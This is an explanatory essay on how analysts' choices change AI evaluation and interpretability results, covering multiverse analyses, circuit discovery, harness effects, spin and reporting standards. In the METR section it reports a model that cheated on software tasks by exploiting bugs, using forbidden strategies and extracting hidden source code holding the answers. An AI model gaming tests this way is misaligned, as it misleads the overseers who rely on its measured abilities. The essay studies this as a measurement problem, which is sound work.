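Suppose a model answers 500 questions, and some of its correct answers are in the wrong format. One evaluator marks these as errors and gets a score of 70%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 74%. Another accepts them and gets 78%, with an interval of 74.4% to 81.6%. The intervals don't overlap, even though both evaluators scored the same answers. With 50,000 questions, each interval would shrink to about ±0.4 points, but the 8-point gap would remain.

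### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible combination of analysis choices and report all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed this for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Before running a statistical test, researchers usually have to decide whom to exclude and how to group the answers, so the same raw data can become many different datasets, each with its own result.

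One example comes from research on whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes. In *Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)*, Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019) quote a finding that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile and whether to count a woman who is dating as single. Other reasonable decisions would have given other p-values.

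A specification curve is a chart of the results of a multiverse analysis. The upper part shows the results in order of size, and the lower part shows which analysis choices produced each one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published the method in 2020, nine years after they warned that undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present almost anything as significant.

A table can do the same for a small, invented case in which a team wants to know how many points a training method adds to a model's score. The team can use either of two prompts, be strict or lenient about answer format, and count unfinished answers as wrong or leave them out.

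| Gain in points | Unfinished answers | Format | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | left out | lenient | B |
| 3.2 | left out | strict | B |
| 2.8 | left out | lenient | A |
| 2.3 | left out | strict | A |
| 0.7 | wrong | lenient | B |
| 0.1 | wrong | strict | B |
| −0.2 | wrong | lenient | A |
| −0.8 | wrong | strict | A |

If each gain has an interval of ±2 points, all four analyses that leave out unfinished answers show a significant improvement, and none of the other four do. The median gain of 1.5 points is not typical of either group. The second column is more informative because it suggests that the new training method makes the model leave more answers unfinished. The team should investigate that before debating average gains.

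All eight results come from the same answers, so they are not independent evidence. Even if every gain in the table were positive, one lucky sample of questions could have produced them all.

### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery to find out whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would submit compatible explanations. The answer could matter for regulation, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and a provider might one day submit a circuit as part of that documentation.

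The model was GPT-2 Small, and the task was the one Asiaee used, in which the model has to work out that John gave a drink to Mary. The tool ranks the model's 32,491 internal connections by importance. The analyst then forms the circuit by keeping enough of the highest-ranked connections to pass a threshold on a performance metric.

Mahale varied seven choices, took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run. For each choice, the last column of the table shows how often two analyses led to different statements when they used the same option for that choice.

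| Choice | Options | Pairs of analyses that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Method of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for ranking connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Way of corrupting the prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompt | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Only five of the ablation methods use corrupted prompts, so the options combine into 18,480 analyses. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement about which layers matter most (early, middle or late) and how many components take part (few, a moderate number or many).

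Mahale then calculated the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of analyses and nᵢ is the number that give statement i. If six analyses out of ten credit early layers and four credit late layers, F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

F was 73.2% across the 7,561 analyses, and its maximum with nine possible statements is about 89%. The most common statement, that early layers and many components are responsible, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that late layers and few components are responsible, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes filing a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it, and even the loosest version of this rule requires 80% agreement.

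Standardising the metric reduces disagreement more than standardising anything else, but 59.4% of pairs still disagree. Standardising the ablation method instead would reduce disagreement very little.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and their size explains much of the 73.2%. Mahale's counts imply that most of the analyses supporting the "early layers" statement found circuits of at least 5,000 connections, so many of the contradictions are between a very large circuit and a small one. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the number of components, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

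About two fifths of the equal-size pairs in that average involve circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which led to the same statement every time. Among smaller circuits of equal size, about 45% of pairs led to different full statements.

Circuit discovery did better than chance in one respect, the consistency of the full statements. At equal size, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits gave different statements, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random sets of connections. The advantage comes mostly from the smallest circuits (45% against 73% at 10 connections). At 1,000 and 2,000 connections, more than half of the pairs of discovered circuits disagreed, while the random sets never did. The random sets agreed only because sets that large touch every component in the model and so always produce the same statement.

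The disagreement would matter less if the different circuits carried out the same computation. Mahale tested this by checking which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits had similar success rates and agreed on 60% of prompts, but this was barely more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, but has not yet run it. The threshold rule discarded only 0.3% of the analyses that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance falls when the circuit is removed, but 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. As a result, comprehensiveness made up 52% of the surviving analyses instead of the planned 25%, and a different threshold rule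 could have changed the headline figure. Mahale's choice of size classes for circuits matters less, since other divisions gave values of F between 70% and 77%.

### Earlier evidence on circuits

Researchers already knew that one of these choices affects a circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces. To calculate faithfulness, a researcher has to replace the activations outside the circuit with something else. The same circuit might have a faithfulness of 0.9 if the researcher uses their mean values and 0.5 if the researcher uses zeros, and many readers would skip the detail of which replacement was used.

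Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders surveyed such details in 2024. According to Mahale, who used their software, the three researchers found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes, and concluded that a score reflects both the circuit and the researcher's choices.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated the effect of the data from the effect of the settings. They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks. To test the effect of the data, they resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, the same as for two circuits of seven connections that share five. It rose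 to about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones instead.

They then kept the data fixed and tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. In one task, the model had to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. Six of the seven circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, differing from it on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. A researcher who tried only one combination would have had a reasonably faithful circuit and no sign that an almost entirely different one was about as faithful.

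On a grammar task the overlaps were higher, between 0.53 and 1, so the instability depends on the behaviour. The measure also treats every connection as equally important. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit with a stable core could therefore look unstable if its peripheral connections change. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

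Some claims about a model's internals are more sensitive than others to a change of definition. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs of each of four small models. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in training every time, but their position in the model varied more. Only the findings about timing held up when Trott measured attention to the previous token in another way.

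### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

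An evaluator has to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheats. If a model makes ten attempts at a task, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheats, its success rate is 40% when cheats count as failures, 67% when they are excluded and 80% when they count as successes. This choice had a much larger effect over the whole set of tasks.

| Scoring of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
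|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR published all three values and said it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

If METR had reported only the first row, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked like an ordinary new model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Readers might also have taken "5 to 40 hours" for the full range of uncertainty, although both other estimates lie outside it. If METR had reported only the last row, the model would have seemed able to do nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

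None of the rules is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to, so counting cheats as failures can underestimate its ability. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats most on hard tasks. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

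Analysis choices matter less in METR's usual results. In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depend on the curve it fits to a model's successes and failures. The standard curve gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Eleven alternatives gave horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so they generally covered the differences.

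With the standard curve, a few unexpected failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated horizon, because they flatten the whole curve and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Leaving out the public tasks had a larger effect, cutting the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the reasonable changes METR tried lowered the horizons of recent models, so the published estimates may be somewhat high even where the intervals are wide enough.

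### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A language model needs a harness to play them, which is software that shows it the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, both in September 2026. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

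The two headline scores differ in another setting as well, the amount of reasoning the model does before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | **62.7%** | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness accounts for 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other. Whether more reasoning helps Astra therefore depends on the harness, which a table with only one harness would not show.

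News coverage still spread a misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is a very large improvement even so. Similarly, a quotation in OpenAI's launch announcement says Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but doesn't name the harness. ARC Prize's post shows that it was the Provider Adapter.

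Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that treats every company's models alike, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through it. OpenAI objects in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually its oldest moves too. OpenAI trains and sells its models with both kinds of memory, and restoring them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter score for predicting what a customer will see. ARC Prize now plans to report both.

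### Settings, suppliers and judges

In a newsletter, the research organisation Epoch AI compared settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Sampling error on 500 problems is only about ±4 points. Two reports that each used a different scaffold could easily have ranked two closely matched models in opposite orders.

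Epoch AI varied the prompt and the amount of randomness for an open OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions, so the 95% confidence interval around each score would be about ±6 points. Epoch AI said the differences were not statistically significant and repeated runs with identical settings varied as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cited the range as evidence that settings matter, without that caveat. A difference between analyses is evidence that the settings matter only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same analysis.

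Some of the largest gaps in scores came from technical faults. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, and some companies returned errors or cut answers off early. One model's scores ranged from about 80% to below 40%. A cut-off answer isn't a defensible alternative method, so these scores need correcting and don't belong in a multiverse analysis.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested language models as judges, using repeated runs as the baseline. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. Rerunning the standard instructions moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than the average for reruns of the two setups, but lowered the overall score by only half a point. Telling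 it to give a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes and lowered the score by 4.1 points, mostly because it declared many more ties.

The changes mostly cancelled out in the average, so the accuracy-first score is about as trustworthy as the standard one for deciding which of the two models is better. That doesn't extend to using the individual verdicts as training data or to flag unsafe answers, because only 26% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

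### Should every analysis count equally?

A multiverse analysis counts every combination of choices equally, however well or badly justified. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and notes that there is no single correct multiverse. If ten sound analyses show an effect and a researcher adds 90 that use a broken measure, only about a tenth will show it. Near-duplicates can also distort the count. In the invented table, 4 of the 8 analyses show a significant gain. If two more rules for leaving out unfinished answers gave much the same results as the existing one, the share would rise to 12 of 16.

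Mahale's study is open to this objection. About a third of the 7,561 circuits have only 10 connections, and these got only about half of the prompts right. A careful analyst would probably reject them. At the other extreme, a circuit with 10,000 connections includes almost a third of the model and explains very little. Including such circuits affects the headline figure, but even among circuits of equal size between 20 and 2,000 connections, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed, depending on the size.

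The usual reply is that researchers should justify their choices before they see the results. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance and repeating each one without changes. Choosing in advance stops researchers from adding analyses until the count suits them, but it also forces them to give a reason for each option, which may be difficult. Short et al. (2026) observe in a guide to multiverse analysis that analysis choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.

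Registration doesn't keep out bad analyses. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports a preregistered multiverse of text-classification methods in which one language model failed completely in 36 cases because its training settings were unsuitable. The paper also concedes that researchers can hardly justify a preferred model in advance when new ones appear faster than anyone can validate them. The 36 failures are worth reporting, since published studies rarely mention such failures, but they aren't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

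METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, so METR couldn't be accused of choosing that rule to get the 11.3-hour result. It still didn't trust the result. Choosing a method in advance protects against selective reporting, but the method can be wrong for a model that behaves in a new way.

Counting analyses equally makes the most sense when they are different ways of answering the same question. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different properties of a circuit, and ARC Prize's harnesses test different conditions, so averaging across them would not answer either question. Even for a single question, the share of analyses that agree is not the probability that they are right. Mahale's 73.2% measures how much the statement depends on the analyst's choices, and it would change with a different list of options.

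Language models will make it easier to produce long lists of analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset (2026)*, AI systems given different methodological preferences analysed the same data and reached different but defensible conclusions. But most of a thousand such analyses might share the habits of one underlying model, and a large majority for one conclusion could reflect only those habits. Readers can allow for this if researchers publish each result beside the choices that produced it. Anyone who thinks unfinished answers should count as wrong can then ignore the top half of the invented table and see that the gain disappears.

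## Equal weight as a reporting standard

Researchers who publish every result beside the choices that produced it still have to decide what goes in the abstract. The hypothetical team could print all 120 numbers in an appendix and open its paper with the 98%. One proposed remedy is to give favourable and unfavourable results equal weight. That could mean treating them as equally strong evidence, describing them in equal detail or displaying them equally prominently, and only some of these proposals are sound.

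### Equal evidential force

Two results don't deserve equal trust just because they point in opposite directions. Suppose a reader thinks a training method has a 50% chance of working, and a study tests it with the usual 5% rate of false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method works after a non-significant result is

(1 − power) / ((1 − power) + 0.95),

and after a significant result it is power / (power + 0.05).

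| Power of the study | Probability that the method works after a significant result | Probability after a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 58% | 49% |
| 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 99% | 95% | 1% |

The study with 210 questions per model, described under negative results, had 7% power, so its null result should lower a reader's probability that there is an effect from 50% to 49%. A reader would be badly wrong to give it the same weight as a significant result from a study with 80% power. A reader can also give a null result too little weight, since a null result at 99% power is far stronger evidence than a positive result at 7% power.

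Strong and weak results can come from the same study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a trial large enough to detect a main effect of d = 0.4, but with only 10% power to detect a plausible difference in that effect between novices and experts. If the trial finds the main effect but no such difference, readers should believe the main effect and conclude almost nothing about whether it differs between the groups.

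In safety testing, the weak null is often the result the developer wants. Red-teamers try to make a model do something harmful, and a report that they failed is good news for the company selling it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a template for such reports, which includes the type of harm, how the testers tried to elicit it, what counts as one trial, and an exact 95% upper bound on the success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, a one-sided upper bound is

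1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That gives an upper bound of 3.0% after 100 attempts and 0.3% after 1,000, assuming the attempts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts come from 20 campaigns of 50 similar prompts each, with a correlation of 0.2 within campaigns, they are equivalent to about 93 independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 3.2%. An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a run with no successes, because every outcome is the same, and so has to assume a plausible upper limit. For harms too rare for any feasible test to detect, the template calls for an explicit statement that null results can't certify the model as safe, together with whatever other evidence the developer is relying on.

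### Equal detail

The case for equal detail is much stronger. An unfavourable result needs the same effect size, interval, sample size and settings as a favourable one, because without them readers can't tell whether a null is strong or weak. Under the ARRIVE guidelines for animal experiments, researchers should report every analysis they performed, including the non-significant ones, with an effect size and a confidence interval for each.

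One reason is that several inconclusive results can add up to a clear one. Suppose four teams each test the same method and estimate a gain of 2 points, with an interval of −0.4 to 4.4. If all four write only "no significant improvement", a reader will count four failures. If the teams publish their estimates and intervals, a reader can combine them into an estimate of 2 points with an interval of 0.8 to 3.2, which is good evidence that the method works.

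Authors should also explain disappointing and pleasing results in equal detail. They tend to look hard for reasons why a disappointing result might be wrong and to accept a pleasing one as it stands. If the invented team spends a paragraph on possible errors in its translation dataset, it should put as much effort into checking whether the wording of the number comparisons gives away the answers. It would have found a more serious problem there.

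An average can hide unfavourable results even in a report that appears complete. Two agents could have the same success rate even if one occasionally returns an answer in the wrong format and the other occasionally deletes a company's database. Researchers at Princeton University recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of their severity alongside average performance.

### Equal prominence

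Authors should decide how prominently to show a result without regard to whether it came out in their favour. This is more workable than requiring equal space, which wouldn't be sensible. If 19 datasets support a claim and one doesn't, giving half the abstract to the exception would mislead readers too.

Authors can test their own reporting by imagining the results reversed. If the invented team's probes had scored 98% on translations and 79% on number comparisons, the team would surely have quoted the translation score in its abstract, so the outcome determined which dataset it chose to quote. A team that commits to quoting the average over its four datasets, or the score on the dataset with the fewest giveaways in the wording, will quote that figure whatever it turns out to be.

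This rule still lets authors emphasise some results over others. A result on which the whole claim depends belongs in the abstract, and a check on a minor setting belongs in an appendix. If the main figure shows only layer 16, the same test is whether the team would still have shown only layer 16 if layer 22 had been better.

### Spin

Authors can report an unfavourable result in favourable terms that keep readers from noticing it. Medical researchers call this spin. In 2010 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 reports of randomised trials whose main outcome was not significant, and found spin in the conclusions of 42 of the abstracts (58%). Authors typically emphasised a favourable result in a subgroup or secondary outcome, or treated a non-significant difference between two treatments as proof that they were equally good.

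These have counterparts in AI research. "Competitive with the best existing method" may mean the new method performed worse. "Comparable performance" may describe a gap of 3 points with an interval of ±8. A paper might report a failed test and then devote its last paragraph to the one dataset where the method did well.

Unlike selective reporting, spin can occur in a paper that reports every number correctly. Papers that criticise a method can contain spin too. Korznikov and colleagues wrote that partly random sparse autoencoders "match" ordinary ones, although their appendix shows ordinary ones ahead in most comparisons. Someone checking for spin should ask which results count against the paper's claim, even when the claim is that something doesn't work.

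### Testing the argument

The argument for equal prominence is that readers act mostly on abstracts and headline figures, and authors choose which results to feature there based on how they turned out. Readers can't correct for this selection if they can't see it, and disclosing it takes authors little effort compared with the harm from the errors the selection causes. If all of this is true, authors should choose their headline results by a rule that ignores the outcome.

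Experimental evidence suggests that the wording of an abstract affects how readers judge a treatment. In 2014 Boutron's team randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read abstracts of cancer trials with a non-significant main outcome, either with their original spin or rewritten without it. Clinicians who read the versions with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect was fairly small and could be close to zero. Clinicians reading about cancer drugs also may not respond like engineers reading about language models.

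The evidence from AI is less direct. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. All the policy specialists among them wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. But a researcher building on a paper usually has to read its methods and appendices. The premise is therefore most plausible for buyers, officials and journalists, who are also least able to spot a weak baseline.

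In many papers, but not all, authors choose headline results by outcome. McGreivy and Hakim's counts from fluid simulation support this, though they can't show that every omission was deliberate. But Hong and colleagues put their disappointing primary result in the abstract, and METR published three very different time horizons for one model. Authors also choose results for good reasons, such as relevance to the question, so a favourable result in the abstract is not by itself a sign of selective reporting.

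Readers can sometimes correct for selection if they know how much there was. In the earlier example, reporting the best of ten equally good variants inflated the score by an expected 3.1 points, which a reader could subtract. Without the number of variants, the reader can't tell whether to subtract nothing, for one variant, or 4.5 points, for fifty.

The strongest part of the argument for equal weight is that general scepticism can correct the average error but still leaves a reward for selective reporting. Suppose half of all papers inflate their main score by 4 points through selection and the other half don't inflate it at all. A reader who knows this but can't tell the papers apart will do best on average by subtracting 2 points from each. The selective papers' scores will then still be 2 points too high, while the careful papers' scores will be 2 points too low.

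Disclosing results that already exist takes little work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, wrote patches of about 30 lines for two open-source agent programs. After each run, the patched program saves a file that can record the settings, the cost and a count of each kind of failure, and publishing that file takes almost no further work.

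Publishing test questions makes it easier for future models to train on them, and publishing details of a successful biological or cyber attack could help someone repeat it. An evaluator can often avoid both problems by publishing a result for each numbered question without the question itself. Equal weight doesn't require new experiments. The invented team would have to report its 120 numbers, but it wouldn't have to run the fuller study that would have produced 480, as long as it says that it never tested its probes on unfamiliar kinds of statement.

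### What existing standards require

ARRIVE is stricter than the main rules in AI because it explicitly covers analyses that found nothing. Authors submitting to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, must answer a checklist question about whether they report error bars or other information on statistical significance. They may answer "no" if they justify it, and the guidance accepts the justification that this would take too much computation. The checklist has no direct question about negative results. Under the closest item, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing resources than the reported experiments did, for example on failed experiments that aren't in the paper. A reader could learn from this disclosure that some experiments failed, but not which ones.

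REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine and political science, covers more of the selection process. Authors should describe how they selected the models they report, justify their baselines, and give uncertainty estimates and explain how they calculated them. The first of these would have exposed a best-of-ten search, but it doesn't oblige authors to publish the other nine scores.

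*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, with examples of good reporting. AI developers can use it as a checklist for the reports they publish with new models, and outsiders can use it to judge those reports. Requiring clear descriptions helps readers assess the evaluations in a report, but readers can't tell whether developers chose between evaluations unless developers also have to list the ones they left out.

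NIST has worked on two relevant documents in 2026. One is AI 800-2, its voluntary draft guidance on benchmark evaluations. According to Princeton researchers, the draft recommends quantifying uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each test item as well as the average. This would show every question a model got wrong, but not whether the evaluator had run a second benchmark and left it out of the report.

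The other document, AI 800-3, is about statistical models for evaluations. Like Miller, NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. An author could exploit this by reporting whichever comparison is significant. Defining the measure explicitly, as NIST advises, makes that harder, especially if the author chooses the measure in advance.

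*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, comes closer to a rule about failed attempts. It recommends that evaluators who adjust their procedure as they go document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The record would therefore include changes that made no difference or lowered the score. However, keeping a record does not mean publishing it, and the interpretation of results is outside the document's scope.

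Guidelines for randomised trials of AI systems describe unpublished null results as a threat to the evidence, and give the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the successful one. In interpretability, Barez and colleagues propose a five-dimension framework for assessing claims and describe growing pressure for claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Falsifiability helps with equal weight because the author has to say what an unfavourable result would be. None of the AI rules described here is as plain as ARRIVE's instruction to report all analyses.

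### How much researchers disclose

Few studies measure whether AI researchers give unfavourable results equal weight, but several have counted how often papers make simpler disclosures. A 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that only about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Papers that omit uncertainty intervals for their favourable results are unlikely to provide good ones for their unfavourable results.

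Reuel and colleagues assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped these into 50,461 sets, each covering one model, one benchmark and one way of scoring. In 96.5% of the sets, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside reports included 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers' reports included 0.0%.

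These figures reflect the database's coverage as well as researchers' habits. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so a setting can be missing from the database but present in the original paper. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 documentation fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for (10.7%), but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies much of this information. The field for preregistration links was empty for every benchmark, but so was another field that the platform doesn't extract and relies on developers to fill in. The lack of links is therefore weak evidence about how many researchers preregister.

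The audit also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where more than one organisation had used the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, which can easily exceed 5 points on a test of 100 questions. Some of these disagreements may therefore be noise, but a reader who saw only one report wouldn't know that the scores disagreed.

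Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied far fewer papers in more depth. They read 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight covered benchmarks for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and four covered ordinary question-and-answer or coding tests. They gave each paper separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it identified the benchmark, described the software around the model, specified the model settings, reported costs and broke down failures. They scored the software description only for the agent benchmarks.

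| Disclosure | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Software around the model | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models. Readers could have used that cost to tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand. Only three of the 12 papers gave full counts of the ways models failed. Others described typical failures without counting them, which lets an author choose the most forgivable examples.

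One person scored all 12 papers in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor might change several scores. If the papers were random samples, the gap of 0.28 between the two groups would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.56. Leaving out the software field would lower the average score for agent papers from 0.38 to 0.36, which contradicts Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that this field pulls the average down. None of the five fields covers error bars or omitted comparisons, so a paper could score 1.0 while reporting selectively.

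*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three frontier model reports from spring 2025. All three predate the standard, so any gaps show what it would change, not how well developers comply with it.

### Two abstracts for the same study

The invented truth-probe study shows what equal weight would change in practice. Suppose each of its test sets has 500 statements. A predictor that reads only the text scores 97% on the number comparisons and 52% on the translations. The other two models score 76% and 74% on translations at their best layers. Here is an abstract that reports the study selectively:

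> Overseers of AI systems need to know whether language models represent the truth of a statement. We trained linear probes on three language models and found a direction that separates true from false statements with 98% accuracy. The probes also performed well on negated statements and translations. Our results show that language models encode truth linearly, which could help make reliable lie detection possible.

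Every number in it is accurate. "Performed well" is spin for 79% on a test where guessing gives 50%, and "encode" suggests that the models use the direction, which the team never tested. The last clause claims a practical benefit for which there is no evidence. Here is an abstract that gives the results equal weight:

> We tested whether linear probes can separate true from false statements in three language models, using four datasets and five layers. In our main model, accuracy at the best layer was 95% on city locations, 93% on negated versions, 98% on number comparisons and 79% on translations (95% interval 75% to 82%). A predictor that used only the text reached 97% on number comparisons but 52% on translations, so the translations are our best evidence that the model represents truth. The other models reached 76% and 74% on translations. We did not test probes on unfamiliar kinds of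 statement or check whether the models use the directions the probes found. All 120 results are in the appendix.

The second abstract is nearly twice as long but still an ordinary length for a conference paper. It mentions only six of the 120 results, so equal weight hasn't turned it into a list. The team also has a better argument, because the 79% result it originally hid beats the text-only predictor by 27 points, while the 98% result beats it by only 1.

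The second version still involves some selection. The team chose the best of five layers using the same statements that supplied the scores, which raises the scores slightly, and the interval isn't adjusted for this. Readers can see from the words "at the best layer" that a choice was made, and can check the other four layers in the appendix. Choosing the layer on separate data would remove the problem.

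### Box-ticking and exploratory work

A checklist can become a formality. An author who has hidden the worst results can still answer "yes" when asked whether the abstract reflects the paper, and a busy reviewer may not check. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work and have seen little uptake. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add that full disclosure doesn't make an experiment sound, since a paper could get a perfect score with a contaminated test or the wrong baseline.

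They found omissions but no false statements in the 12 papers, and concluded that software should record the details automatically instead of leaving reviewers to look for what is missing. This could also make box-ticking harder, as could checklists that ask for a fact instead of an assurance. "How many variants did you test?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Did you report your results fairly?", and a false answer to it would clearly be a lie.

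A more serious objection is that requiring equal detail, if applied literally, would discourage researchers from exploring at all. A researcher exploring a new model might try 300 directions in a week and find two that do anything interesting. Writing up the 298 failures as carefully as the successes would take much longer than the search, and most readers would learn nothing from them.

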